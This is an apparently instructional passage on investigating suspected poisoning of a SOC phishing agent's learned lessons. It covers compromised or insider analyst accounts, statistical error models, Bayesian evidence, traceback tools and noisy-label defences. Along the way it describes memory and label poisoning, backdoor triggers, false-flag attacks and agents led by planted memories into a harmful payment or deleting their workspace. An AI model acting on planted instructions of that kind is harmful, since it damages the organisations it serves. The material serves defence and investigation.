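Automated accounts need special attention because people may also use them. Microsoft allows a company to run its phishing agent under an existing user account but recommends a dedicated one with a recognizable name. If a company uses an employee's account, the agent's verdicts and the employee's appear under the same name. The agent's account also has the permissions needed to teach the agent, so anyone able to sign in to it could submit corrections. Microsoft recommends a long expiration date for such an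 account, which makes it a convenient target. People should rarely sign in to it, but they may have an honest reason, such as renewing the agent's authentication after it expires.

### Busy accounts and promoted analysts

An account can look suspicious because its owner handles many of the alerts. Suppose one analyst on a team of nine made four of the five wrong closures in the invented case. If all nine had handled equal shares of the alerts about those machines, the chance of a particular analyst making at least four of the five would be about 0.0007, and the chance that at least one of the nine would do so would be about 0.006. But if this analyst is the server specialist and handled 60 percent of the closures, the chance is 0.34.

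Promotion can create the same false impression. De Berk's superiors rated her as an excellent nurse and gave her harder tasks. At about the same time, according to Green and colleagues, management moved babies with genetic birth defects from intensive care to her ward, and deaths there rose. A SOC that promotes a good analyst will probably give them harder alerts and wider permissions in the same week. The analyst will then make more errors even if they are as careful as before. Their error rate should therefore be compared with that of other analysts who handle alerts of similar difficulty.

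Even a strong statistical association with one person doesn't show what that person did. In 1988, prosecutors in Maryland accused the nurse Jane Bolding of killing patients with potassium chloride. She had been the primary nurse during 57 cardiac arrests, while no other nurse had had more than five in comparable periods. An epidemiologist put the odds of this happening by chance at 1 in 100 trillion. Green and colleagues recount that the judge acquitted her because the statistics showed she was present but didn't connect her to a criminal act. Similarly, a high error count under someone's name in a SOC doesn't establish deliberate poisoning, though a session log or a payment could connect the person to it.

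Investigators should also not treat an analyst's personality as evidence of poisoning. Suspicion of de Berk grew partly from gossip about her childhood and character. An analyst who dislikes the new AI agent and complains about it may correct it more often than colleagues do, and so have more chances to correct it wrongly.

### Estimating each analyst's errors without an answer key

Counting each account's errors requires knowing the right labels. If several people label the same cases, statistical annotator models can instead estimate each person's error rates from the labels alone. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents the classic model, which was motivated by errors in patient records.

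Their model gives each person a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person assigns each label to cases of each true class. An invented analyst might have this one:

| True class | Recorded as malicious | Recorded as benign trigger | Recorded as false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Malicious** | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| **Benign trigger** | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| **False positive** | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.70 |

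This analyst often confuses benign triggers with false positives but misses only one attack in ten. A single error rate would hide the difference.

Nobody knows the true classes at the start, so the calculation alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the people:

1. Take the majority label for each alert as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate each analyst's confusion matrix, and the share of alerts in each class, as if the provisional answers were correct.
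3. Use those estimates to recalculate the probability that each alert belongs to each class. Analysts with lower error rates now have more influence.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

Suppose that 10 percent of alerts are malicious and that three analysts label one alert. A and B each catch 60 percent of attacks and correctly clear 95 percent of harmless alerts. C catches 90 percent and clears 99 percent. A and B call the alert benign, and C calls it malicious. The two possibilities have these weights:

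- malicious: 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.0144
- benign: 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0081

The probability that the alert is malicious is 0.0144 ÷ (0.0144 + 0.0081), or 64 percent, even though most of the analysts called it benign. When the calculation returns to step 2, it counts 0.64 of a missed attack against each of A and B.

Multiplying the figures for A and B is valid only if they make their mistakes independently. If B copied A's note, the two labels should count as one, and the probability would be 81 percent. Copied notes and shared misunderstandings are common in a SOC, so a model of this kind will tend to overstate how likely a label is to be correct whenever analysts agree on it.

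The model also needs overlapping labels, but most SOCs have only one disposition per alert. Walter and Irwig's *Estimation of test error rates, disease prevalence and relative risk* reviews medical methods for estimating error rates without a definitive answer, which they say is possible under certain conditions. Three independent labels per case are generally enough for a simple model, while two require extra assumptions. A SOC could get these labels from the duplicate cases in its blind review. Adding gold cases is better still, because their known answers can reveal mistakes that the labelers share.

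### Useful, random and inverted labelers

With only two labels, a confusion matrix reduces to two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of malicious alerts that an analyst calls malicious. Specificity is the share of benign alerts that the analyst calls benign. Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, combine them in one score:

score = (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

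They use "spammer" for someone whose labels are unrelated to the truth, such as a crowd worker who clicks at random to get paid. A spammer's sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, which gives a score of 0. A perfect labeler has a sum of 2 and a score of 1.

The following invented analysts all work on a queue in which 5 percent of alerts are malicious:

| Analyst | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sum | Score | Accuracy |
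|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.85 | 0.72 | 94.75% |
| Closes everything as benign | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 95% |
| Calls 30% malicious at random | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1 | 0 | 68% |
| Reverses most labels | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 5.25% |

Attacks are so rare that the analyst who closes every alert is slightly more accurate than the careful one. A SOC that ranks its analysts by accuracy would therefore place the analyst who never catches an attack above the careful one.

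The score alone isn't enough, as the last row shows. Squaring removes the minus sign, so an analyst who reverses most labels gets the same score as the careful one. In a sense the two are equally informative, since anyone who knows about the reversal can flip the labels back. Raykar and Yu call labelers with a sum below 1 malicious. In a SOC, the cause is more likely a misunderstanding that a conversation would usually clear up, such as an analyst who thinks the menu is for recording whether the AI was right rather than whether the email was phishing.

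An attacker has little reason to behave like either the random or the reversed labeler. Suppose an insider closes 2,000 alerts and makes 40 ordinary errors, for an accuracy of 98 percent. If the insider also adds five false labels to protect one domain, accuracy falls to 97.75 percent. Chance alone would typically change the number of errors by about six in either direction.

Sensitivity changes more. If 100 of the 2,000 alerts were malicious and 10 of the ordinary errors were missed attacks, the five extra misses lower the insider's sensitivity from 90 to 85 percent. But an honest analyst with a true sensitivity of 90 percent would score 85 percent or lower in about 7 percent of samples of this size. On a team of nine such analysts, at least one would score that low about half the time.

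Those figures assume that the SOC knows the right answer for all 2,000 alerts. If it reviews a random tenth of them, it has a 59 percent chance of missing all five false labels. An annotator model can identify someone who is careless everywhere, but it can find someone who is dishonest about one domain only if the labels are grouped by indicator.

### Labelers who work together

Some methods flag unusual labelers without assuming that everyone's errors follow the same statistical pattern. Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017), in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, assign penalties for disagreement. Their simpler method ignores cases where everyone chose the same label. In every other case, each person gets a penalty of 1 divided by the number of people who chose that person's label. If four analysts call an alert benign and one calls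 it malicious, the four get a penalty of 1/4 each and the fifth gets 1. The method treats people with a high average penalty as suspects.

When Jagabathula and colleagues removed up to ten suspects at a time from five real crowdsourcing datasets, six standard methods for inferring the right labels became 9.8 percent more accurate on average. The people removed weren't necessarily attackers, because they count anyone whose labels depart from the honest pattern as an adversary, including someone who lazily picks the same answer every time. Their method also misclassifies honest people who make many errors, so a SOC that used it to look for saboteurs would mostly flag trainees.

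It can also fail in the opposite direction if attackers coordinate. Suppose three honest analysts label every alert correctly and an intruder uses four stolen accounts to label every alert incorrectly. The honest analysts each get a penalty of 1/3 and the stolen accounts each get 1/4, so the honest analysts look worse. Jagabathula and colleagues propose a second method for this. It penalizes one person on each side of each disputed case and spreads the penalties as evenly as possible. Someone who takes part in many disputes then accumulates penalties even when allies agree with them.

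That method limits the damage but doesn't reliably identify the attackers. Jagabathula and colleagues prove that a group of coordinated attackers can sometimes make themselves indistinguishable from an equal number of perfectly accurate workers. In the simplest case, one analyst labels everything correctly, one attacker reverses every label, and the labels alone don't show which set is true. The proof assumes that no other information is available. A SOC also has gold cases and sign-in logs, and in the two-person case one verified answer is enough to tell the honest analyst from the attacker.

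*Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* presents a method that can estimate error rates even when almost half of the workers collude perfectly and make errors that depend on the task. But the remaining majority must make independent errors at the same rate on every task. Honest analysts don't meet that condition if they all find supplier invoices harder to label than password resets.

A simpler check is to compare pairs of accounts. Suppose two analysts labeled the same 400 alerts and each got about 20 wrong. If their errors were independent, they would share one on average. Nine shared errors would be far more than that, but honest analysts also make the same mistakes on hard alerts. The investigator should therefore compare the pair with other pairs who labeled the same alerts. If most pairs share seven to ten errors, nine is normal. If most share two or three, the investigator should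 check whether the two accounts have used the same device, acted within seconds of each other or written nearly identical comments. A copied template could explain the similar comments, but it would not explain a shared device.

In many SOCs, these methods have little data to use, because only one analyst closes each alert and feedback from one account is enough to teach the agent. An attacker who controls such an account doesn't have to outvote other analysts, and so doesn't need accomplices.

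### When every account record looks normal

If an attacker deceived Marsh by arranging the evidence, none of the account checks will find anything unusual. Marsh signed in from the usual laptop during a scheduled shift, took an alert from the assigned queue and had held the same permissions for months. The activity log shows a search for the supplier's name, which makes this closure look more careful than most. Marsh's long-term accuracy is unaffected.

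Normal records therefore count against a stolen account, and to a lesser extent against an insider, but they don't count against induced error.

Comparing analysts can even hide induced error. Suppose five analysts review the invoice email. Four find the announcement from the purchasing department and call the email legitimate. The fifth phones the supplier and calls it phishing. The four will look reliable because they agree, and the method that penalizes disagreement will penalize the only correct analyst the most.

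The investigator should instead examine the evidence that the analyst relied on, and establish who could have created each item, when it appeared and whether anything independently confirms it. In Marsh's case, the investigator would check the sign-in log of the purchasing mailbox, the registration date of the billing domain and the list of people who received the newsletters, and would call the supplier. An unknown device in the mailbox log on the day of the announcement would be evidence of an attacker that no record of Marsh's own account could have provided.

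## Combine the evidence and decide what to do

A stranger's device in the purchasing mailbox's log would nearly settle Marsh's case. Most investigations turn up weaker signs, such as a cluster of errors, a suspicious date or an odd sign-in, each of which could have an innocent explanation. Investigators can use Bayes' rule to calculate how strongly these signs together point to poisoning, but the result can be badly wrong if they count the same evidence twice.

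### Prior odds, likelihood ratios and the posterior

In this invented case, someone used an analyst's account to mark a malicious file-sharing link as harmless. The agent learned from that correction to treat links from one customer of that service as safe. Reviewers have confirmed that the label was wrong. Before looking at any other evidence, the team puts the probability that such a label is deliberate at 1 in 1,000, based on its own error rate and exposure.

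The calculation works with odds. A probability of 1 in 1,000 means one deliberate label for every 999 honest ones, so the prior odds are 1 to 999. Each piece of evidence then gets a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that evidence is under poisoning than under honest error:

| Evidence | Probability under poisoning | Probability under honest error | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
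| Other wrong labels cluster on the same service | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| The correction came during an intrusion | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| The account used an unfamiliar device | 40% | 2% | 20 |

If the three signs are independent, the team can multiply their ratios:

posterior odds = prior odds × 5 × 10 × 20 = 1,000 ÷ 999

The posterior is the probability after taking the evidence into account. It equals odds ÷ (1 + odds), which is about 50 percent here. Each of the three signs would alarm an investigator, but together they raise the probability of poisoning only this far because deliberate mislabeling was so rare to begin with.

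### When one cause explains two signs

Suppose the intrusion set off a surge of alerts, and the SOC called in an off-duty analyst who worked from home on a personal laptop. That would explain both the timing and the unfamiliar device, even if no attacker had tampered with the label.

To allow for this, the team has to estimate how often honest errors that show one sign also show the other. Unfamiliar devices appear in 2 percent of all honest errors, but in this case they appear in about 13 percent of those made during an intrusion. Both signs therefore occur together in 5 percent × 13.3 percent, or 0.67 percent, of honest errors. If the signs are unrelated in poisoned cases, they occur together in 50 percent × 40 percent, or 20 percent, of poisoned cases. The joint ratio is 20 ÷ 0.67, or about 30, compared with 200 from multiplying the separate ratios.

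With the cluster included, the posterior odds are 5 × 30 ÷ 999, or a probability of about 13 percent. Once the team has counted the timing, the device multiplies the odds by only 3.

The surge might also explain the cluster if many of the extra alerts concerned the same service. If the cluster then adds no further evidence, the probability falls to about 3 percent. Before multiplying any ratios, the investigator should consider, for each pair of signs, whether an ordinary event could have produced both.

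### How far the answer moves

SOCs rarely measure these ratios. They can estimate how likely the evidence is under honest error by running the same checks on ordinary mistakes, but hardly any SOC has enough confirmed poisonings to estimate how likely it is under poisoning.

Analysts can put an upper limit on the likelihood ratio even if they can measure only how often honest error produces the evidence. The probability of the evidence under poisoning can't exceed 100 percent, so the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the probability under honest error. If honest error produces a cluster as large as the observed one on 2.2 percent of domains, the ratio for that cluster is at most 45. If it produces the observed timing 53 percent of the time, the ratio is at most 1.9, however suspicious the dates look. And if none of 300 honest errors came from an unfamiliar device, the true rate could still be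 about 1 percent, so the sample doesn't support a ratio above 100.

The answer is also very sensitive to guesses. If all three ratios in the original calculation were half as large, the probability would be 11 percent instead of 50. If they were all twice as large, it would be 89 percent. The prior matters just as much:

| Prior probability | Combined ratio 30 | Combined ratio 150 | Combined ratio 1,000 |
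|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6,000 | 0.5% | 2.4% | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.9% | 13% | 50% |
| 1 in 134 | 18% | 53% | 88% |
| 1 in 34 | 48% | 82% | 97% |

A team should therefore report a range and name the assumptions that affect it most. The calculation is still useful because it makes people state how often they think a sign appears in innocent cases, and someone can then check that estimate.

Likelihood ratios also depend on the kind of poisoning. At the high end of the earlier invented estimates, a team could expect 0.2 false corrections a year from stolen accounts, 0.05 from insiders and 0.2 from errors induced by arranged evidence. Suppose account records look normal in 10 percent of account thefts, 90 percent of insider cases, and every case of induced or honest error. Completely normal records, like Marsh's, then have a likelihood ratio of about 0.6, so they barely lower the odds of poisoning.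 But they raise the share of induced error among the deliberate cases from 44 to 75 percent.

### Three decisions, three standards of proof

A 13 percent probability of deliberate poisoning may be ample reason to suspend a lesson, a borderline reason to look for an intruder, and no reason to accuse anyone, because these actions differ in how much harm a mistake would do and whom it would harm.

**Suspending a lesson.** If the team already knows that a lesson is false, it should suspend it whatever the cause. The harder case is a lesson that may be mostly right, such as one about a file-sharing customer whose links are nearly all harmless. Suppose that suspending it means re-triaging 200 alerts that the agent closed with its help. At 10 minutes each, this takes 33 hours. The team assumes that an attack exploiting the lesson would cost 2,000 hours, and that suspension would prevent it. Suspension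 is then worthwhile if

probability of poisoning > 33 ÷ 2,000, or about 1.7 percent

Both 13 and 50 percent are far above this threshold, so the team can act before settling the argument about the surge. If each alert took half an hour, the threshold would be 5 percent, and suspension would still be the better choice. But if an attack would cost only 200 hours, the threshold at 10 minutes per alert would be 17 percent, which is between the two estimates, and the team would need to settle the argument first. These thresholds are probably too high because they leave out the harm from learning an honest analyst's mistakes.

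**Opening an intrusion investigation**  Suppose a full search for an intruder takes 120 hours and, if there is one, has an even chance of preventing the 2,000-hour loss. The search then saves 1,000 hours on average in a poisoned case, so it is worth doing when the probability of poisoning is above 12 percent (120/1,000). A probability of 13 percent is barely above that, so a quick check could change the decision. If the company's device register confirms that the laptop belongs to the off-duty analyst, the device is no longer evidence of poisoning, and the probability drops to about 5 percent.

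The decision to **accuse a person** shouldn't rest on a comparison of hours, because a false accusation harms someone who gains nothing from the hours saved. The posterior is also the probability that someone manipulated the label, not that the analyst did. In the high-end estimates above, insiders made only one in nine deliberate false corrections. If the evidence fits all three routes equally well, a 50 percent probability of poisoning means about a 6 percent probability that the analyst is a malicious insider. An unfamiliar device would lower that further, since a thief is more likely than an insider to use one.

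Green and colleagues describe the same difficulty in medical cases. In most murder trials, everyone agrees that someone was killed and the question is who did it. When a nurse is suspected because many patients died, it is also uncertain whether anyone killed them. In Leiden University's *‘In a normal murder case, you actually have a body’* (2023), the statistician Richard Gill warns that investigators who have only a suspicious cluster of deaths may assume there is a murderer and look for evidence that fits.

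A wrong label is weak evidence of misconduct. Before treating an analyst as a suspect, the team should have independent evidence of manipulation, such as a payment or messages exchanged with the attacker. It should also have ruled out both a stolen account and staged evidence, as far as the records allow.

### The investigation in order

The order matters because some steps destroy or distort what later steps need.

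1. **Preserve the logs and the agent's memory.** Save the lesson, the analyst's comment, the sign-in and mailbox logs, and a list of the lessons the agent used for each verdict, if the system records one. According to Microsoft, its phishing agent's decisions and reasoning go into the audit logs of Purview, the company's compliance service. If the agent has to stop, pause it, because removing it deletes the feedback.
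2. **Suspend the lesson in a way that someone can reverse.** When an administrator rejects a lesson in Microsoft's agent, the agent stops using it but keeps the record. The documentation describes no way to reinstate it, and each alert can teach the agent only once. Save the exact wording, since restoring a sound lesson may mean teaching it again from another alert.
3. **Re-label the affected alerts blind,** mixed with alerts that the lesson didn't affect.
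4. **Replay past alerts with and without the lesson.** Use the copy of the memory from step 1, so that the suspension doesn't change the results.
5. **Trace the evidence the analyst saw** back to its source.
6. **Interview the analyst.** By now the team knows which questions the records leave open.

If a thief may still be using the analyst's account, the team can make a short phone call much earlier to ask whether the analyst made the correction. The full interview should wait, because an investigator who knows little will tend to ask leading questions, and a guilty insider would learn what the team suspects while they could still delete evidence. The interviewer should ask what the analyst looked at and why it was convincing before revealing how the case turned out.

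Replay measures both the damage and the benefit of a lesson. Suppose the agent closes 180 of the 200 alerts with the lesson and 150 without it. Blind reviewers find that 4 of the 30 alerts that changed were malicious. The lesson caused the agent to miss 4 attacks and spared analysts 26 unnecessary reviews. If the agent closed a fifth malicious alert both with and without the lesson, something else caused that mistake.

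Language models can give different verdicts on the same input, so the team should also replay some alerts several times unchanged. If one verdict in ten flips anyway, a change in 30 of 200 is weaker evidence that the lesson had an effect. Where the vendor offers no replay, the team can suspend the lesson, submit copies of the old emails, and compare the new verdicts with those on record. The copies should include some emails that the lesson never affected, to help detect whether the vendor has updated the model in the meantime.

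Reading the lessons is a poor substitute for replaying them. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes an agent that makes a harmful payment after retrieving two memories, one suspicious-looking and one normal-looking. The suspicious one is a decoy, and the payment stops only when someone neutralizes the normal-looking one. However, testing each memory separately takes one run per memory. If the agent used five lessons for each of 200 alerts, the team would need 1,000 runs.

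Investigators have to trace beyond the agent's own records. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that deleted its own workspace. The audit traced the deletion to a stored "maintenance rule", and the rule to the outside input that had planted it. In Marsh's case, the agent's records lead from a verdict to the lesson and then to Marsh's comment, where they end. The announcement from the purchasing mailbox appears only in Marsh's search history and the mail logs.

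### What poisoning traceback can identify

Researchers have automated parts of this work. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, set out to find the training records behind a neural network's mistake. Their method starts from one input that the network classified wrongly and proceeds by elimination:

1. It groups the training records by their effect on the network's parameters.
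2. It makes the network "unlearn" one group, which approximates retraining without those records.
3. If the mistake remains, that group wasn't needed to produce it, and the method discards the group as innocent.
4. It repeats the process on the remaining records until it can't discard any more.

Working with groups of records is necessary because a single poisoned record often has little effect. In tests on image recognition and malware classification, at least 98.4 percent of the records the method flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8 percent of all poisoned records.

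A SOC could in principle apply this to a classifier that learns from dispositions, if it has kept the model and all the training data. But a SOC's data are mostly harmless alerts, and *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that the method works less well when the training data are unbalanced.

The larger problem is that the method detects influence but not intent. Suppose analysts honestly mislabel a group of fake invoices, and the classifier then misses another one. Unlearning those labels would correct the mistake, just as it would if an attacker had entered them. Shan and colleagues tested their method on mistakes that poisoning hadn't caused, and it produced no false positives. But those mistakes came from manipulated inputs or the network's ordinary inaccuracy, not from a cluster of honest but wrong training labels.

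They also warn of "false flag" attacks, in which someone crafts a mistake so that the method traces it to an innocent data supplier. They conclude that assigning blame requires reliable records of where the data came from, and that a person should confirm the result before anyone takes lasting action.

Later methods deal with systems that look up stored texts before answering, which is closer to an agent that looks up lessons. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, which uses a language model to check whether each retrieved text encourages the wrong answer that a user reported. It removes the texts that do, retrieves replacements and repeats the check. Its accuracy was between 97.4 and 99.6 percent against three attacks on three datasets. If the same wrong answer comes back after the removal, RAGForensics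 classifies it as not caused by an attack.

That conclusion is useful for clearing a lesson, but a flag from RAGForensics doesn't show that a lesson was planted. RAGForensics prompts its judging model to ignore whether a text is correct, so it would presumably flag an honest analyst's mistaken note as readily as a planted one.

A later system, RAGOrigin, scores each text on how closely it matches the question and how strongly it pushes the model toward the wrong answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, report that it still worked with 16.7 million stored texts. They assume that people who report wrong answers are honest, and consider it infeasible to assign responsibility reliably if they aren't. A SOC can't assume this, because an intruder with an analyst's account could report a correct verdict as wrong and cause the tracing system to flag a sound lesson as the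 cause.

The method closest to testing an agent's lessons comes from Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*. For each harmful event, it removes one retrieved memory at a time and runs the event again:

influence of a memory = harm in the original run − harm in the run without it

It adds up these scores across all events. It also checks whether each memory contradicts others on similar subjects, and removes the memories with the highest combined score. In a question-answering test with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the attack's success rate fell from 70 percent to zero. Replay alone left it at 32 percent, and the contradiction check alone at 46 percent. A SOC that only removes lessons one at a time may therefore miss some harmful ones.

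MemAudit worked in this test when up to 20 percent of the memories were poisoned, but at 25 percent the attack still succeeded 60 percent of the time after cleanup. In a shopping test, MemAudit stopped working somewhere between 15 and 24 percent. Tan and colleagues explain that as the share of poisoned memories grows, they begin to reinforce one another, so removing one changes little and none looks out of place.

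Three false lessons about the same domain could hide one another in the same way, even in an otherwise clean memory. The team should therefore also replay alerts with whole groups of lessons removed, such as all those from one account or about one domain. If many lessons are bad, restoring the memory to its state before the intrusion may be better.

Removing the original lesson may also not be enough if the agent has written new ones under its influence. *MemoryDojo* (2026) separately tracks this as propagation, in which poison spreads to new memories or to previously harmless ones when they are rewritten. The team should find lessons that the agent created or changed after the suspicious one, and replay those too.

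None of these methods proves intent. The researchers planted the poison in their experiments, so almost every harmful record was deliberate. In a SOC, most harmful records are probably honest mistakes, so a traceback result should lead to a search for the record's origin.

### Five possible findings

The investigation should end in one of these findings:

| Finding | Evidence that supports it | What to do |
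|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The analyst entered the label, the evidence was authentic, and colleagues make similar mistakes | Correct the label and fix the cause, such as an unclear rule |
| Malicious insider | The analyst entered the label, and independent evidence shows that they knew it was false and meant to help an attacker | Remove access, involve legal and personnel staff, and review the account's other labels |
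| Stolen account | Someone else's device or session entered the label, or the analyst was demonstrably elsewhere | End all sessions, replace the credentials, and remove everything the intruder taught |
| Induced error | The analyst entered the label in good faith, but an attacker had created or altered the evidence | Secure the source of the false evidence and find out who else relied on it |
| Undetermined | Important records are missing, or the evidence fits several findings | Keep the lesson suspended and list what is missing |

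An analyst whose account was stolen or who was deceived by an attacker should be told explicitly that the investigation has cleared them. Colleagues may have noticed the questions and the suspended access, and they would draw their own conclusions if nobody said anything. An analyst under suspicion should see the evidence and have a chance to explain it before anyone makes a finding.

"Undetermined" will probably be a common result, especially when sign-in logs have expired or a mailbox belongs to another company. It shouldn't go in anyone's personnel file. The team should keep these cases out of the baseline error rate, since some may be poisoned.

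## Whether training methods for noisy labels also stop poisoning

An investigation can take days and still end as "undetermined". A SOC would need fewer investigations if its triage system could learn from partly wrong labels without reproducing the errors. Researchers have developed many training methods for this purpose, mostly to handle accidental errors. The methods suit systems that train on thousands of labels, such as the classifier at Sophos, and they work well when mistakes are scattered. They give much less protection against an attacker who chooses which labels to change, and one of them can spread the attacker's labels to similar alerts.

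### Random errors and chosen errors in theory

Random noise is the easiest kind to handle, provided each label flips independently. A learner can still find the right rule if it has enough examples and knows an upper limit on the noise rate that is below one half. If chance flips 30 percent of the labels, correct labels still outnumber wrong ones by about seven to three for every kind of email, so the rule that agrees with the most labels is the right one. Searching for that rule can take an impractical amount of computing, but Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, point out that many fast algorithms can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy under such noise.

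Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, replace chance with an opponent. Each time the learner asks for an example, there is a fixed probability that the opponent supplies it. The opponent can make up the whole example, email and label alike, and knows both the true rule and the current state of the learning algorithm. If the learner has to keep its error rate below *e* on malicious and harmless examples alike, the opponent's share of the examples must be below

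*e* ÷ (1 + *e*)

Training that aims for 10 percent error can therefore tolerate at most about 9 percent malicious examples, and training that aims for 1 percent error can tolerate just under 1 percent. This limit applies to nearly every type of rule, and neither more data nor a better algorithm can raise it.

The proof describes two situations that look identical to the learner. In this invented version, the learner receives 100 emails labeled malicious and 100 labeled harmless, and the opponent supplies 20 of each. Sender A is a criminal and sender B is an honest supplier. The 80 genuine malicious examples are 60 from well-known criminals and 20 from A, and the opponent adds 20 from B. The 80 genuine harmless examples are 60 from well-known partners and 20 from B, and the opponent adds 20 from A. If B were the criminal and A the supplier, the opponent could do the reverse and produce the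 same 200 examples. The learner can only guess which sender is the criminal, and a wrong guess misses 20 of every 80 genuine malicious emails. This matches the formula, which gives a limit of 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 20 percent, for a target of 25 percent error.

The limit assumes the worst possible mix of emails and an opponent who can invent them. An insider who can only change dispositions is weaker than this opponent, but an attacker who sends the emails and controls an analyst's account can supply both the example and the label. Changing labels alone can still do a lot of harm. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) describes an all-knowing attacker who does this and causes damage that researchers had thought required the ability to send false updates to the model during training.

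Kearns and Li also show, more encouragingly, that with enough data and unlimited computing time, a learner can keep its error rate below *e* if the malicious share of the examples is less than a quarter of *e*. If 0.4 percent of the examples are malicious, the learner can keep its error rate to just over 1.6 percent. But this limit applies to the average error across all examples. If the attacker's domain sends 1 percent of all phishing email, the system can misjudge every one of those emails and still stay within the limit.

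In Kearns and Li's basic model, the opponent can corrupt only randomly selected examples. Under nasty noise, the opponent sees the whole dataset and then chooses which examples to corrupt, which is closer to an insider searching the queue for the right alerts to close. Blanc and colleagues prove that this extra freedom makes almost no difference for fast algorithms that must work on any data distribution. If the distribution is fixed in advance, however, the extra freedom can lower the tolerable noise by an arbitrarily large factor for some problems, assuming that standard cryptography is secure.

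They also prove that the loss is only about a factor of two for algorithms that ignore contradictory pairs, meaning the same example with opposite labels. A SOC still has reason to keep such pairs. In their model, at least one label in each pair must come from the opponent, and a learner that uses this clue can sometimes tolerate more malicious noise than one that doesn't. In a SOC the wrong label may be an honest mistake, but the pair still gives an investigator a place to look.

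### Equal numbers of errors, unequal damage

Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, tested how much it matters which points are mislabeled. They generated artificial data with up to ten classes and 100 training points per class, then trained a small neural network on labels flipped in various patterns. When they spread the flips evenly over points and wrong classes, the network stayed accurate up to a tipping point. According to their theory, this point is 90 percent wrong labels for ten classes and 50 percent for two. When they flipped the labels of points that most clearly belonged to their class, accuracy dropped significantly at only 10 to 20 percent wrong labels. Several recent methods for handling noisy labels also lost accuracy when the errors depended on the points' features, the properties a model uses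 to make predictions.

Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared random label flips with a targeted attack on the same classifiers. In one test on 8,000 images of handwritten digits, flipping 20 percent of the labels at random lowered the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, from 90 to 83 percent. The accuracy of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, fell only from 94.75 to 94 percent.

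The targeted attack added a small white square to the corner of some training images and labeled those images "0". With 5 percent of the training images altered, the random forest, which had best withstood random errors, classified every nonzero digit with the square as a zero. It was still 94.8 percent accurate on ordinary images, so its overall accuracy did not reveal the attack.

This attack went beyond label flipping because it also changed the images. Phishers can change the input too, because they write the emails. An unusual phrase in the footer could work as the white square did if an accomplice or a deceived analyst marks enough emails containing it as harmless.

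### Loss correction and confident learning

A hypothetical case makes the main methods easier to compare. A SOC has 10,000 labeled emails, including 50 similar phishing emails from one campaign, and an attacker has gotten 40 of those 50 labeled harmless. Those 40 wrong labels are 0.4 percent of the data, far fewer than the 200 that honest analysts would produce at a 2 percent error rate.

Training a classifier means reducing its loss, a number that measures how badly its predictions fit the recorded labels. Loss correction allows for the possibility that the recorded label is wrong. Suppose the SOC knows that analysts mark 10 percent of phishing emails as harmless and 1 percent of harmless emails as phishing. If the model gives an email a 99 percent probability of being phishing, ordinary training treats a "harmless" label as a 1-in-100 surprise and changes the model a lot to fit it. With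 the correction, the expected probability of a "harmless" label is

0.99 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.99 = about 0.11

The label is now much less surprising, so it changes the model less. *Training Convolutional Networks with Noisy Labels* (2014) describes a forerunner of this method, in which the network learns the flip probabilities from the noisy data.

The correction assumes that every email of a given class has the same chance of a wrong label. The attacker has made the error rate 80 percent in one campaign and left it at 10 percent elsewhere. The corrected model sees a group in which 80 percent of labels say "harmless" and looks for the share of phishing, *p*, that would explain them:

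0.10*p* + 0.99(1 − *p*) = 0.80

The solution is about 21 percent. Without the correction the estimate would be 20 percent, and the truth is 100 percent.

The 2014 paper tests what it calls adversarial noise, but this only changes labels, at fixed rates, to classes that are easily confused with the true one. Nobody picks which individual examples to mislabel.

Results were less encouraging in a test where the labels to flip were chosen deliberately. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) included an older correction that assumes each label is equally likely to be flipped, independently of the others. The test used 2,000 artificial data points and flipped the labels of points far from the boundary between the classes. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the corrected classifier reached 75.4 percent accuracy at its best, compared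 with 75.3 percent for the same type of classifier without correction. On clean data, the correction lowered accuracy by almost three percentage points.

Confident learning searches for the wrong labels themselves. Northcutt and Jiang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, proceed roughly as follows:

1. They divide the data into parts and predict each example's class with a model trained on the other parts.
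2. For each class, they take the model's average confidence on examples with that label as a threshold.
3. They count the examples that carry one label but exceed the threshold for another, and use the counts to estimate how often each kind of error occurs.
4. They rank the suspicious examples, remove the worst and retrain.

The method found label errors in a collection of handwritten digits that people had assumed was error-free. It also estimated that 645 missile images in ImageNet, a large image collection, had the broader label "projectile".

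Like loss correction, the method models errors as depending only on the class. It also needs the model in step 1 to be right about the examples it checks. In the invented case, the attacker's labels are in every part of the data, so the model learns from them too. It will predict "harmless" for most of the campaign, and the method will not flag the 40 false labels. If the model's confidence exceeds the threshold, the method will flag the 10 correct labels instead.

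### Methods that trust the labels a network learns first

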